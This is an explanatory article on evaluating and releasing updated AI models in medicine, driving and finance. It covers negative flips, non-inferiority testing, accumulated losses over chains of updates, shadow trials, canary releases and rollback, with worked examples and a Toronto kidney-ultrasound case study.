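# Staged rollout and rollback of AI model updates in medicine, driving and finance

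## What a model update changes, and the stages of a release

A staged rollout replaces an AI model already in use with a newer version in steps, so that faults in the new version appear while few people depend on it. Hospitals use AI models to read scans and rank patients by risk. Car makers use them to recognise pedestrians and steer, and banks use them to score loan applicants, flag fraud and trade. The makers of these models usually change them after they go into service, by retraining them on newer data, giving them new inputs, correcting faults or moving them to cheaper hardware. For each change, someone has to decide whether the new version should replace the old one, how quickly, and what would make them bring the old one back.

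Average performance is a poor guide to that decision. A new version can make fewer mistakes overall but fail patients, drivers or borrowers whom the old version served well, and the people releasing it may not know who is affected.

### What the update replaces

A model uses a set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an output, such as a probability of pneumonia. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples as closely as possible. The ordinary software around the weights includes preprocessing code, which resizes the image or fills in a missing blood pressure, and a threshold that determines which probabilities raise an alert. A language model also has a prompt, the written instructions sent with each request. "Model update" here means any change to the weights or to something around them that can alter a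 deployed model's outputs.

The definition has to be that wide. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) counts changes to a clinical AI's model, instructions and tools, and also to the record templates it reads, which a hospital might well redesign without anyone thinking of the AI. A change to the software that runs the weights counts too. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) kept the weights of a small language model fixed and gave it the same 500 questions under seven combinations of serving software and number format. Compared with a high-precision reference, the most likely first token (a word or piece of a word) changed on between 0.6% and 7.4% of the questions. Running the questions in batches of 50 instead of one at a time changed it on 1%. A different first token does not necessarily mean a wrong answer. For the five combinations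 closest to the reference, every change was among the 39 questions on which two tokens were almost tied.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a hospital tests two versions of a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, on the same 1,000 stored cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 910 right. The new version is right on 40 cases the old one got wrong, and wrong on 30 the old one got right. Both are right on 870 and wrong on 60. Accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but 70 results have changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

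Each of the 30 lost cases is a negative flip. Behavioural regression is the broader term for a case, or a whole class of cases, that the old version handled acceptably and the new one does not. Whether 40 gains justify 30 losses depends on which cases they are. Missing 30 strokes would do more harm than misreading 30 borderline skin lesions scattered across a year's patients, but the accuracy figures would be the same.

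Published flip rates can't always be compared directly, because researchers divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all cases, which gives 3.0% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old version got right, which gives 3.3%.

### Why retraining moves cases that nobody meant to touch

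When a programmer lowers a fever alarm's threshold from 38.5 to 38.0 °C, anyone who reads the code can see that the result changes only for patients between those two temperatures. A neural network cannot be edited this way. Its weights are shared among cases, so an adjustment that corrects one group of images also shifts the outputs for others. Training also aims at a low average error, and many settings of the weights reach about the same average while making mistakes on different cases.

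Yan and colleagues showed how large this effect can be even when overall accuracy does not improve. They compared two copies of one image-recognition network, trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses balance, swapping one copy for the other makes about 52 of every 1,000 images go from right to wrong.

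The same thing happens with medical records. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, found that repeated training on identical data gave significantly different results for individual patients while the overall metrics remained stable. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured this variation by training models 100 times on the same 500 simulated patients, changing only the random seed. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, one neural network's estimates ranged over about 14 percentage points. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, gave the same estimates every time when fitted by a deterministic method. When they drew a fresh sample of training patients for each run, its estimates ranged over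 26 points and the network's over 49. A simple model fitted this way therefore avoids the randomness of training, but its estimates still change with new data, which is the usual reason for retraining.

Adding new inputs to a model can also make it worse at identifying patients who lack those inputs. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) used 78,475 stored emergency visits to simulate an update that hospitals often make, adding laboratory results to a risk model. The model listed the 20% of patients it rated most likely to need admission. With laboratory results, the list included more of the admitted patients overall. Among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, it included 4.2%, compared with 18.8% when the same model was retrained on its old inputs. Nothing about these patients had changed, but patients with test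 results had taken their places on the list. Records from a second hospital gave similar figures, 4.9% against 22.6%, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset.

Updates to language models can also break tasks that the old version handled, even when the new version is more accurate overall. Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive releases of small open-weight models, in which the newer version was on average 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate. On a set of 164 programming problems, each update still broke between 10 and 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. The regression rate can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which used models to judge search results, reports a rate of 28.0% under one prompt and 11.5% under another when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. A customer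 who uses a different prompt can therefore learn rather little from a supplier's own figures.

Model updates differ from ordinary software updates in degree. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned manufacturers that a small local change to software can have a large effect elsewhere in the system. It told them to test the parts they did not edit but might have disturbed. With conventional code, engineers can at least work out which parts those are. After retraining a model, they cannot narrow the search this way and need to check all of its behaviour again.

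The FDA had evidence for its warning. Of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, it traced 242 (7.7%) to software failures, and 192 of those (79%) to defects introduced by changes made after the product's first production and distribution. These figures describe 1990s software, and no recent figure replaces them directly. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, reviewed 162 recalls of AI devices and found 68 under the heading "software design", against only 4 under "software design change" and 3 under "software change control". These counts don't show that updates have become safe, because the headings record the cause of a defect as the manufacturer classified it, and a fault under "software design" may have arrived with the first version or a later one. Chen and colleagues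 attribute 46% of the AI recalls to software causes, against 9% for other devices that the FDA cleared by the same route, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls of AI devices to software.

### The stages in order

Web companies developed most of the release stages described below because test environments never match live service exactly and tests do not cover every situation, as *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook for reliability engineers, explains. Machine-learning engineers feel this problem more sharply. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites a practitioner interview study whose title includes the words "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

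The first stage is offline evaluation, in which the team tests the new version on stored data or in simulation before it receives any live input. Because the right answers are usually known, the team can count flips, as in the example above, and compare the result with acceptance criteria, which are thresholds it set before testing. A failure at this stage harms nobody. But stored cases may differ from live input, because they come from the past and from particular sites, and have often been cleaned up.

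In shadow mode, the new version runs on live inputs beside the old one, and the system records its outputs but nobody acts on them. In medicine this is usually called a silent trial. This stage shows how the new version handles current patients or traffic, late and malformed records, and real volumes of work. Wu and Xu point out that a fixed offline test set does not test the batch sizes and prompt lengths of live service, and they found that changing the batch size alone can alter outputs. During this stage, people are still exposed to the old version's mistakes. In the example, these include 40 in every 1,000 cases that the new version would have got right.

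Shadow mode cannot show the consequences of acting on an output, which is a serious gap for physical machines. A web service can split requests between two copies of a program, but a robot has only one set of actuators, so *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) runs the shadow version in a parallel simulator. Cars have the same problem. If the new version would have braked and the old one did not, everything the sensors record afterwards follows from the old version's choice.

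In a canary release, a small share of users, sites or vehicles get the new version and act on its outputs, while the rest keep the old version. This is the first stage at which the team can see what people do with the new outputs and what happens to them as a result. It is also the first stage at which the new version can hurt someone, and the risk falls on the small group that has it, whose members may never have agreed to go first. In Google's example of the benefit, a faulty release fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1%.

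That example makes the method look somewhat more effective than it is for model releases. A failing web server returns an error code at once, but a misread scan produces no such signal. If 5% of the 1,000 cases went to the new classifier, it would handle 50 of them, with one or two negative flips and about two corrections, and neither would show on a chart of error rates. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that the research behind canary releases concerns software judged by user engagement or system metrics. Few formal studies have examined whether it transfers to models whose input data keep shifting.

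Wider release raises the new version's share of use in steps, and the team decides at each step whether to continue or stop. "Staged rollout" means the whole sequence of widening releases. Each step adds sites with different scanners or roads with different weather and, most importantly, more cases. A situation that arises once in 10,000 cases will probably not appear in a canary release of 500, but will appear about ten times in 100,000. Each step also exposes more people to the risk and shrinks the group still on the old version. Once that group is gone, the team can only compare results from before and after the update, which Google calls risky because other things may have changed in the meantime.

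Monitoring continues for as long as the version is in service, and everyone who depends on the model now bears the risk. Only this stage lasts long enough to catch slow outcomes, such as a cancer that appears two years after a clear scan, or gradual changes in the patients. Re-running a fixed set of old failures shows whether they have come back, but it does not test new kinds of case. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends that clinicians also review new cases. If a second AI model grades the first one's outputs, the grader may change too, and the team then has to work out which model changed.

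Rollback returns the deployed system to an earlier version. It comes last in the list but has to be ready from the canary release onwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows full deployment only after the team has tested both rollback and monitoring. A rollback can show whether the update caused a problem, since a problem that continues under the old version must have another cause. Rollback can fail if the team restores only the weights. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* treats the model and the data definitions and transformations it depends on as the unit to restore.

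Rollback also undoes an update's improvements. In the example, it recovers the 30 lost cases but gives up the 40 gained. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* measured both directions for one pair of models. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, and moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. The alternative is to fix forward, which means correcting the bad release with a newer version. This keeps the gains, but the fault stays live while engineers write and test the correction.

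### How medicine, driving and finance differ

The stages of a release are much the same in medicine, driving and finance, but the sectors differ in who runs each stage, how quickly mistakes surface and when a regulator steps in.

| Sector | Who controls the release | How soon an error shows | When a regulator acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The manufacturer issues the version; the hospital often decides when to install it. Hospitals also update models of their own. | Hours for a false alarm on a ward, months or years for a missed early tumour | For devices, largely before: a significant change needs FDA authorisation unless a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of changes agreed in advance, covers it |
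| Driving | The manufacturer for private cars, usually over a wireless network; the fleet operator for driverless taxis | Seconds for a collision, but millions of miles for a rare fault | In the United States mostly after, through recalls; European authorities approve vehicle types beforehand |
| Finance | The bank or trading firm, except where a supplier runs the model | Minutes for a trading error, months or years for a bad loan | Mostly after, when supervisors examine how a bank manages its models; some models that set capital requirements need approval first |

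Even with advance approval from the FDA, the manufacturer has the final responsibility for showing that its software is valid, both before and after a change. Chen and colleagues write that, in the United States, manufacturers start most device recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one in the rare case where a company fails to act on a danger to health.

Control over a release is most concentrated in a driverless taxi fleet, where one company can install a version, monitor it and withdraw it from every vehicle. A device manufacturer may have customers on several versions at once and depend on hospitals to report problems. Banks hold most of the controls themselves but often wait longest to learn how well a new version works. They eventually see the default when they wrongly approve a loan, but may never learn that a new version turned down an applicant who would have repaid, because there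 is no loan to track.

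## Comparing the new version with the old before release

An offline evaluation is usually quick to run. It is harder to decide beforehand which cases to use, what to measure, and how much loss to accept in return for the update's benefits.

### Setting the acceptance criteria

Developers should compare the two versions on held-out cases, meaning cases they did not use to train or tune either version. Models tend to score better on cases they were trained on, so any overlap favours the version that trained on them. Overlap is a particular risk with updates, because the most convenient extra training data for the new version is often the data developers used to test the old one.

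For a model that answers yes or no about a disease, the usual measures are sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease for whom it answers yes, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease for whom it answers no. Lowering the threshold for a yes raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so a team that sets a criterion for only one of them can approve an update that makes the other much worse.

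Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, combine the measures in one rule. An update is acceptable if no measure falls by more than its non-inferiority margin and at least one measure improves. The second condition blocks changes that improve none of the measures. They note that companies have used such changes to hinder competitors and prolong patents. A margin of zero would be too strict for many purposes, since it would reject an update that greatly improved specificity but slightly lowered sensitivity.

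Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. Feng and colleagues describe ContaCT, software that looks for blocked large vessels in brain scans, which had a sensitivity of 87% in its manufacturer's evaluation. A 5-point margin would allow an update to lower that to 82%, raising missed blockages from 13 to 18 in every 100. Whether that is tolerable depends on what patients get in exchange. Clinicians have to make that judgement before they see any results, because afterwards a team can always find a margin that its new version passes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that manufacturers define their criteria in advance and do not release a change that fails them.

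### A worked test

Suppose the test set contains 400 patients with the disease. The old version finds 352 of them, a sensitivity of 88%. The new version misses 14 that the old one found and finds 10 that the old one missed, which brings its total to 348, or 87%.

| | New version finds | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds** | 338 | 14 |
| **Old version misses** | 10 | 38 |

This is a paired comparison, because both versions judge the same patients. Only the 24 patients on whom they disagree help to show which is better. With b for the losses, c for the gains and n for all patients with the disease, the change in sensitivity is d = (c − b)/n, here −4/400 or −1 percentage point. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is:

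d ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The square root is 4.89. Dividing by 400 and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.024, or 2.4 points either way, so the interval runs from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least the margin. With a 5-point margin, the team rejects that assumption only if the whole interval for the difference lies above −5. Here the observed difference is −1 point and the interval extends 2.4 points either way, so its lower end is −3.4 and the update passes on sensitivity. It would have failed with a 3-point margin. If the team had tested the two versions on separate groups of 400 patients, the interval would have extended about 4.6 points either way, and the same 1-point loss would have failed the 5-point margin too. Testing both versions on the same patients removes much of the noise that comes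 from some patients being harder to diagnose than others.

Now take a subgroup of 40 of these patients, perhaps those whose scans came from one older machine. If gains and losses occur at the same rates, the estimate is still a 1-point loss, but the interval is 7.6 points either way, from a loss of 8.6 to a gain of 6.6. The true change could be well past the margin or a solid improvement, and the test settles nothing. (At these rates, one or two patients would account for all the losses. With counts that small the formula is itself unreliable, and a statistician would use an exact method.)

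Teams sometimes report an inconclusive comparison as "no significant difference". This is true but badly misleading, because a small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two models. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, so a shortage of data counts against release.

An update can also pass overall while doing much worse on the subgroup. If 8 of the 14 losses and none of the gains were among those 40 patients, their sensitivity would drop by 20 points and the result for the full 400 would not change. Forty patients are enough to detect a loss of that size, but not to rule out a moderate one. At the rates in the example, a subgroup would need about 144 patients with the disease for an update with an observed 1-point loss to pass at a 5-point margin. It would need about 290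 for an update with a true 1-point loss to have an 80% chance of passing. A team without that many can collect more cases from the group or hold back the update for those patients. If it releases the update to them anyway, it should record that it has not ruled out a loss larger than the margin.

### Counting and reducing negative flips

The non-inferiority test offsets the 14 negative flips with the 10 gains, but a correct diagnosis for one patient does not make up for a missed diagnosis in another. Counting the flips separately avoids this problem. A common measure is the compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which here is 338 out of 352, or 96%. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes a companion measure, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made, which here is 38 out of 52,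 or 73%. The remaining errors, about a quarter of the total, would surprise someone who knew the old version well.

For a model that ranks patients by risk, a team can instead count the pairs of patients that the old version ordered correctly and the new one reverses, as in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023). An update can also make a model easier to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts the inputs that an attacker can manipulate to fool the new version but not the old one. All these counts depend on knowing the right answer, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that it is unknown in some settings.

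Starting the new version's training from the old version's weights does not prevent flips, as Yan and colleagues found, although it seems the natural remedy. Most methods that do reduce them change what training rewards. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a short version of their *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), add a penalty to the usual training loss:

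total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

With a larger λ, training penalizes a new error more heavily than an old one that persists. Distillation, a related method, trains the new version to imitate the old version's outputs. Yan and colleagues use a form of distillation that concentrates on the cases the old version got right, so that the new version copies fewer of the old one's mistakes. A team can also average the outputs of several models, which reduces the effect of random variation in any single training run but requires running all of the models.

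Making an update compatible with the old version usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. Bansal and colleagues tried their penalty on models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit default. Without the penalty, an update trained on 5,000 examples instead of 200 was better overall in every case, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the old version's correct answers. Most real updates involve a much smaller increase in data, so their flip rates should be lower. As the researchers raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, so a developer has little reason not to raise it that far. After that, each further gain in compatibility reduced performance more. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) improved the trade-off by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for certain users, by fitting the penalty to each user, but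 this adds a version to test for every user.

A stricter approach forbids most changes. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model that answers questions about images to decline unanswerable questions. It leaves the answering model unchanged, so the only possible change is from an answer to a refusal. It sets the threshold for refusing by measuring how many correct answers would be lost on held-out images. This suits an update with one narrow purpose, but it would not help a team that needs the new version to give better answers.

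These methods treat every flip as equally harmful unless the developers weight the cases, so someone with clinical knowledge still has to review the 14 lost patients one by one.

### When a better model makes its user worse

Flips do further harm when a person relies on the model. A doctor who has worked with a model for a year learns when she can trust it and when to check its output. If an update changes which cases the model gets wrong, she will keep trusting it in cases where it now fails.

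Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which paid online workers judged 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI named Marvin. A worker who accepted the advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead pay for a perfect answer and break even. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects, such as blue squares, Marvin got wrong.

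After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update. If their Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Workers with the compatible update did better than before. Those with the incompatible one scored lower than workers whose Marvin was not updated, because they had to relearn its errors.

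The payoffs show how this can happen. A worker who knows the old Marvin perfectly accepts 80 answers in every 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose the updated Marvin makes 15 errors in 100, all on objects the worker has learned to trust. If the worker still accepts its answers on the same 80 objects, the 65 correct ones earn $2.60 and the 15 wrong ones cost $2.40, leaving 20 cents.

How far this carries over to a hospital is uncertain. The workers got feedback after every object in the game, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn of a missed tumour, so relearning could take far longer. But the game was designed so that the workers had no expertise of their own, and a radiologist can spot some errors without knowing anything about the model.

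No direct replication appears to exist. The closest later experiment is *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), in which 252 people matched faces in American Civil War photographs with the help of one of two face-recognition models, which could switch without notice between searches. In a benchmark, the older model found 54% of the correct matches and the newer one 76%. The share that participants found rose only from 56% to 63%, and they made about as many false matches with either model. When asked whether the model had changed since their last search, they were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. This supports the view that much of a model's improvement can fail to carry over to the team's results. The experiment doesn't test whether an update can make a team worse, because the models switched too often for anyone to form habits.

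If users can't be relied on to notice an update, someone has to show them what has changed, using well-chosen examples. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct a simulated agent that collected balls on a grid and then judge whether its updated behaviour was better. Participants tended to assume that their corrections had helped. They detected bad updates significantly more often when they saw both versions side by side in a situation chosen to make the versions' scores differ most. A grid game is very different from a clinic, but the method is easy to copy. People who will approve or use a release can look first at the cases where the two versions disagree most.

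### Losses that add up over a chain of updates

The example update lost 1 point and passed. If each later update also loses 1 point against its predecessor, it will pass too, but after ten such updates sensitivity will have fallen by 10 points, twice the margin. Drug researchers saw this problem in trials that compared each new drug with the last one to pass, and they call it bio-creep.

Errors in the tests add to the problem. If a manufacturer submits 20 unacceptable versions, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

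Feng and colleagues simulated several approval rules with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every two proposals together lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second, proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

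| Approval rule | Proposals that slowly worsen | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original, never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, testing each update against the last approved version let about nine updates through, and the model lost 7.3 points, with a similar fall in specificity. Testing against the original held the loss to about 1 point, because the reference was fixed and small losses could not accumulate undetected. The same rule did poorly in the second simulation because, once the model had improved by 10 points, a later version could lose that entire gain and still pass against the weak original.

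Making both comparisons, as the FDA's guidance recommends, sets a fixed minimum for performance and limits how much it can drop with each update, but still leaves some room for creep. A model that has improved from 70% to 80% can get slightly worse with each update, staying within the allowed margin of the previous version, until it reaches the minimum of 65%. Comparing each new version with every version approved so far, or at least with the best of them, prevents this gradual decline, which is why the last rule in the table does well in both simulations.

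That rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps, because the tests share one allowance for error. But it delays good updates, which would leave patients with a worse model in the meantime. When the simulated manufacturer offered large, real improvements at every step, sensitivity over the whole period averaged 75.3% under this rule, 77.1% with tests against the last version alone and 79.0% with no tests. All three ended at about 80%.

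These simulations show that creep can happen, but not how often. Feng and colleagues designed the first one to produce it. When their simulated manufacturer instead retrained on a growing body of data, every rule that allowed updates finished at about 95% sensitivity. The results also assume that patients stay much the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) stresses that the limit on errors holds only under that assumption. In a simulation where which version was better kept changing with the population, the strict rule averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

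### Test sets that wear out

A test set also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it across updates. They study the cases one version failed, adjust the next version and test it on the same cases. Scores then rise partly because the model has improved and partly because the developers have fitted it to the 400 patients in the test set, even if no test case ever enters the training data.

Selection alone can cause this. If a team tests 20 candidate versions, all exactly as good as the old one, and each disagrees with the old one on 24 of the 400 patients, the best candidate will look about 2.3 points better than the old version, provided chance affects the candidates independently. If the team releases that candidate and reports its score, the apparent improvement is due to chance. Picking the best score could also let a version that is really 6 points worse pass a test with a 5-point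 margin more often than the test's stated error rate allows.

In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Manufacturers can have people outside the development team run the test and report only a pass or a fail, or they can keep a second test set that nobody opens until the final candidate is ready. The cleanest option is to collect fresh data. Feng and colleagues' error limits rely on testing each version only on cases collected after the developers proposed it. New cases need new diagnoses, which can take months, and the team also has to run the old version on them, because its score on last year's patients is no longer a fair comparison.

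### Replaying known scenes for driving

Developers deliberately reuse the cases in a regression suite, a collection that every new version must handle before release. These suites are especially useful in driving, where a random sample of ordinary miles would contain hardly any dangerous situations. Mohanty and colleagues recount that in September 2023 a Tesla swerved at speed towards a highway median after its owner received a new version of the driver-assistance software, and several other drivers reported similar problems. Engineers can turn a recording of such an event into a permanent test scene.

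Each scene needs a pass condition, such as no collision, a minimum gap to a pedestrian or a limit on hard braking. The team runs the old and new versions through the whole library and lists the scenes that the old one passes and the new one fails. Engineers can also vary a recorded scene by making a car cut in faster or a child step out later, and they can script scenes that no vehicle has encountered.

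A recording can test perception directly, by showing whether the new version detects a cyclist in the stored images. Testing decisions is harder, because the recording depends on what the car did at the time. If the new version brakes earlier, a simulator must generate what the sensors would have picked up and how other road users would have reacted. If the car behind simply repeats its recorded path, it may hit the braking car when a real driver would have avoided the crash. If the simulated drivers are too careful, the new version can pass with a manoeuvre that would cause a crash on a real road. Artificial images and simplified physics, such as that of tyres on wet tarmac, also make the simulation less realistic.

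Running both versions in the same simulator cancels out some of the simulator's faults, because they affect both results. A fault that affects only one version still distorts the comparison, for example when artificial textures confuse a new perception network more than the old one. A team can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by staging some of the scenes on a test track, or by checking whether the old version behaves in simulation as it did on the recorded drive. The new version has no road record to check against, which is one reason to run it next on live data without acting on its outputs.

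Engineers choose the test scenes for their difficulty, so the pass rate does not estimate safety on the road. A team cannot infer crashes per million miles from a 2% failure rate on a library of near-misses unless it also knows how often each kind of scene occurs. Even if a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen scenes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

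## Running the new version in shadow mode

Setting up a shadow run is mostly ordinary engineering. The harder part is finding out afterwards which version was right.

### The procedure

1. Copy each live input at the moment the old version receives it, and send the copy to the new version. If the copy also contains a laboratory result that arrived an hour later, the new version will look better than it will be in service.
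2. Store the new version's outputs where users cannot see them. A nurse who sees a warning may act on it and so change the outcome that the team meant to compare with the prediction.
3. Block any action with effects outside the test, such as paging a doctor, placing an order or braking, and record the attempt instead.
4. Log both versions' outputs, with the time, version number, threshold, response time and any error. A version that returns nothing on 2% of inputs can look excellent on the other 98%.
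5. Obtain the true outcomes, if possible from a source that does not depend on either version, such as a biopsy.
6. Review the cases on which the versions disagree, without telling the reviewers which version gave which answer.
7. Apply the rule for passing that the team wrote before the run began. It should cover technical failures and important subgroups as well as overall accuracy.

Blocking actions makes it hard to test a language model that works in several steps, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If the software blocks the model's order for a blood test, no result comes back, and the model's next steps respond to a situation that would not have arisen in live use. The team can compare the two versions reliably only up to the first blocked action.

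If a model answers yes or no, reviewers can count the gains and losses by labelling only the cases on which the two versions disagree, which were 70 of the 1,000 in the earlier example. However, they would miss the 60 cases that both versions got wrong, and they could not calculate either version's sensitivity. To estimate the shared errors and sensitivity, the team also has to label a random sample of the cases on which the versions agree.

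The old version can also affect which outcomes the team discovers. Patients it flags get a second scan, which may find a tumour. If only the new version flags a patient, that patient goes home without the scan, so the team can miss a tumour and count a correct warning as a false alarm. An independent doctor can correct for this by examining a sample of the patients whom only the new version flagged. The protocol must also specify what staff should do if they notice that the new version has flagged a dangerous condition that nobody is treating, since staying silent could harm the patient.

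### How long to run it

Broken inputs show up quickly. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, a team has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 inputs, which a busy laboratory may process in a day. A small loss of sensitivity takes far longer to detect. In the worked test above, 400 patients with the disease were enough to measure the change to within 2.4 points. At a hospital where 2% of scans show the disease, a team would need 20,000 scans to find 400 such patients. That would take 100 days at 200 scans a day, and the team would then have to wait for the diagnoses.

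The run should also last long enough to include night shifts, weekends and, for a bank, the end of a month. A team that cannot wait years for an outcome such as loan default has to use an earlier sign, such as a missed payment. The team should fix the end date in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. If it checks the results every week and stops at the first good one, a bad version is more likely to pass.

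### The kidney model in Toronto

The best-documented example of what a silent trial can catch comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated from ultrasound images whether a kidney would need surgery. The patients were infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys caused by poor drainage of urine. Most cases resolve without treatment, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. To find these children, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radiation and a catheter.

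The researchers had 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 children and held back a random 20% for testing. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on the test set, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients' images while the doctors, who did not see the predictions, treated the children as usual. The AUROC on these 523 examinations was 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0% because the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

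The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after the same cropping and normalisation. They first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, which raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Blanking out either input raised it to 0.57 at most.

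The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. Putting the PNGs through the original processing steps did not help, but when the researchers also saved the results as JPEGs and read them back in, the AUROC rose to 0.85. With the images alone, without age or side, it was 0.84. So the patients had shifted, but this explained little of the drop in performance. JPEG compression discards some fine detail, unlike PNG, and the network had probably come to depend on traces of the compression that a doctor would never notice. The offline test could not have revealed this, because the held-back images had the same format as the training images.

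By then the researchers had used the trial data to repair the model, so its score on those data was no longer a fair test. They retrained it on the old and new examinations together and ran a second silent trial, with 711 examinations from 202 children. The AUROC was 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

Kwong and colleagues present this as a full recovery, which is true of AUROC, but specificity was 15 points lower than in the original offline test, and the model raised about four false alarms for every obstructed kidney it found. The researchers had set the threshold to give a sensitivity of 90%, but on live patients the same procedure produced a model that flagged patients more readily than they had intended. Comparing only AUROC would miss this, so a team also has to check the threshold on live data.

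The subgroup results are also less reassuring than they look. Sensitivity was at least 95% for both sexes, for kidneys on either side, and for every scanner make and postal area that had obstructed cases. It was 100% for girls, but the second trial included only six examinations of obstructed kidneys in girls, so the true sensitivity could be as low as about 61%. Several examinations could also come from the same child, so the trial had fewer independent cases than examinations.

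This model was new, so there was no earlier version to run beside it. But an update could fail in the same way if it changed the image processing, or if the hospital had changed its image archive since the developers collected their data.

### What silent trials usually measure

Few silent trials look this closely at why a model fails. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led from Adelaide University, covers 75 articles published between 2015 and 2025, selected from 891 found in three databases. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUROC, precision and predictive values. Far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against clinicians' findings about the patients in that setting, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The articles also included relatively little on how staff would use the model or what patients and clinicians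 thought of it.

No formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial, and the studies used different names for it. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others did the bare minimum. A hospital told that an update "passed its silent trial" should therefore ask who established the true diagnoses, and how.

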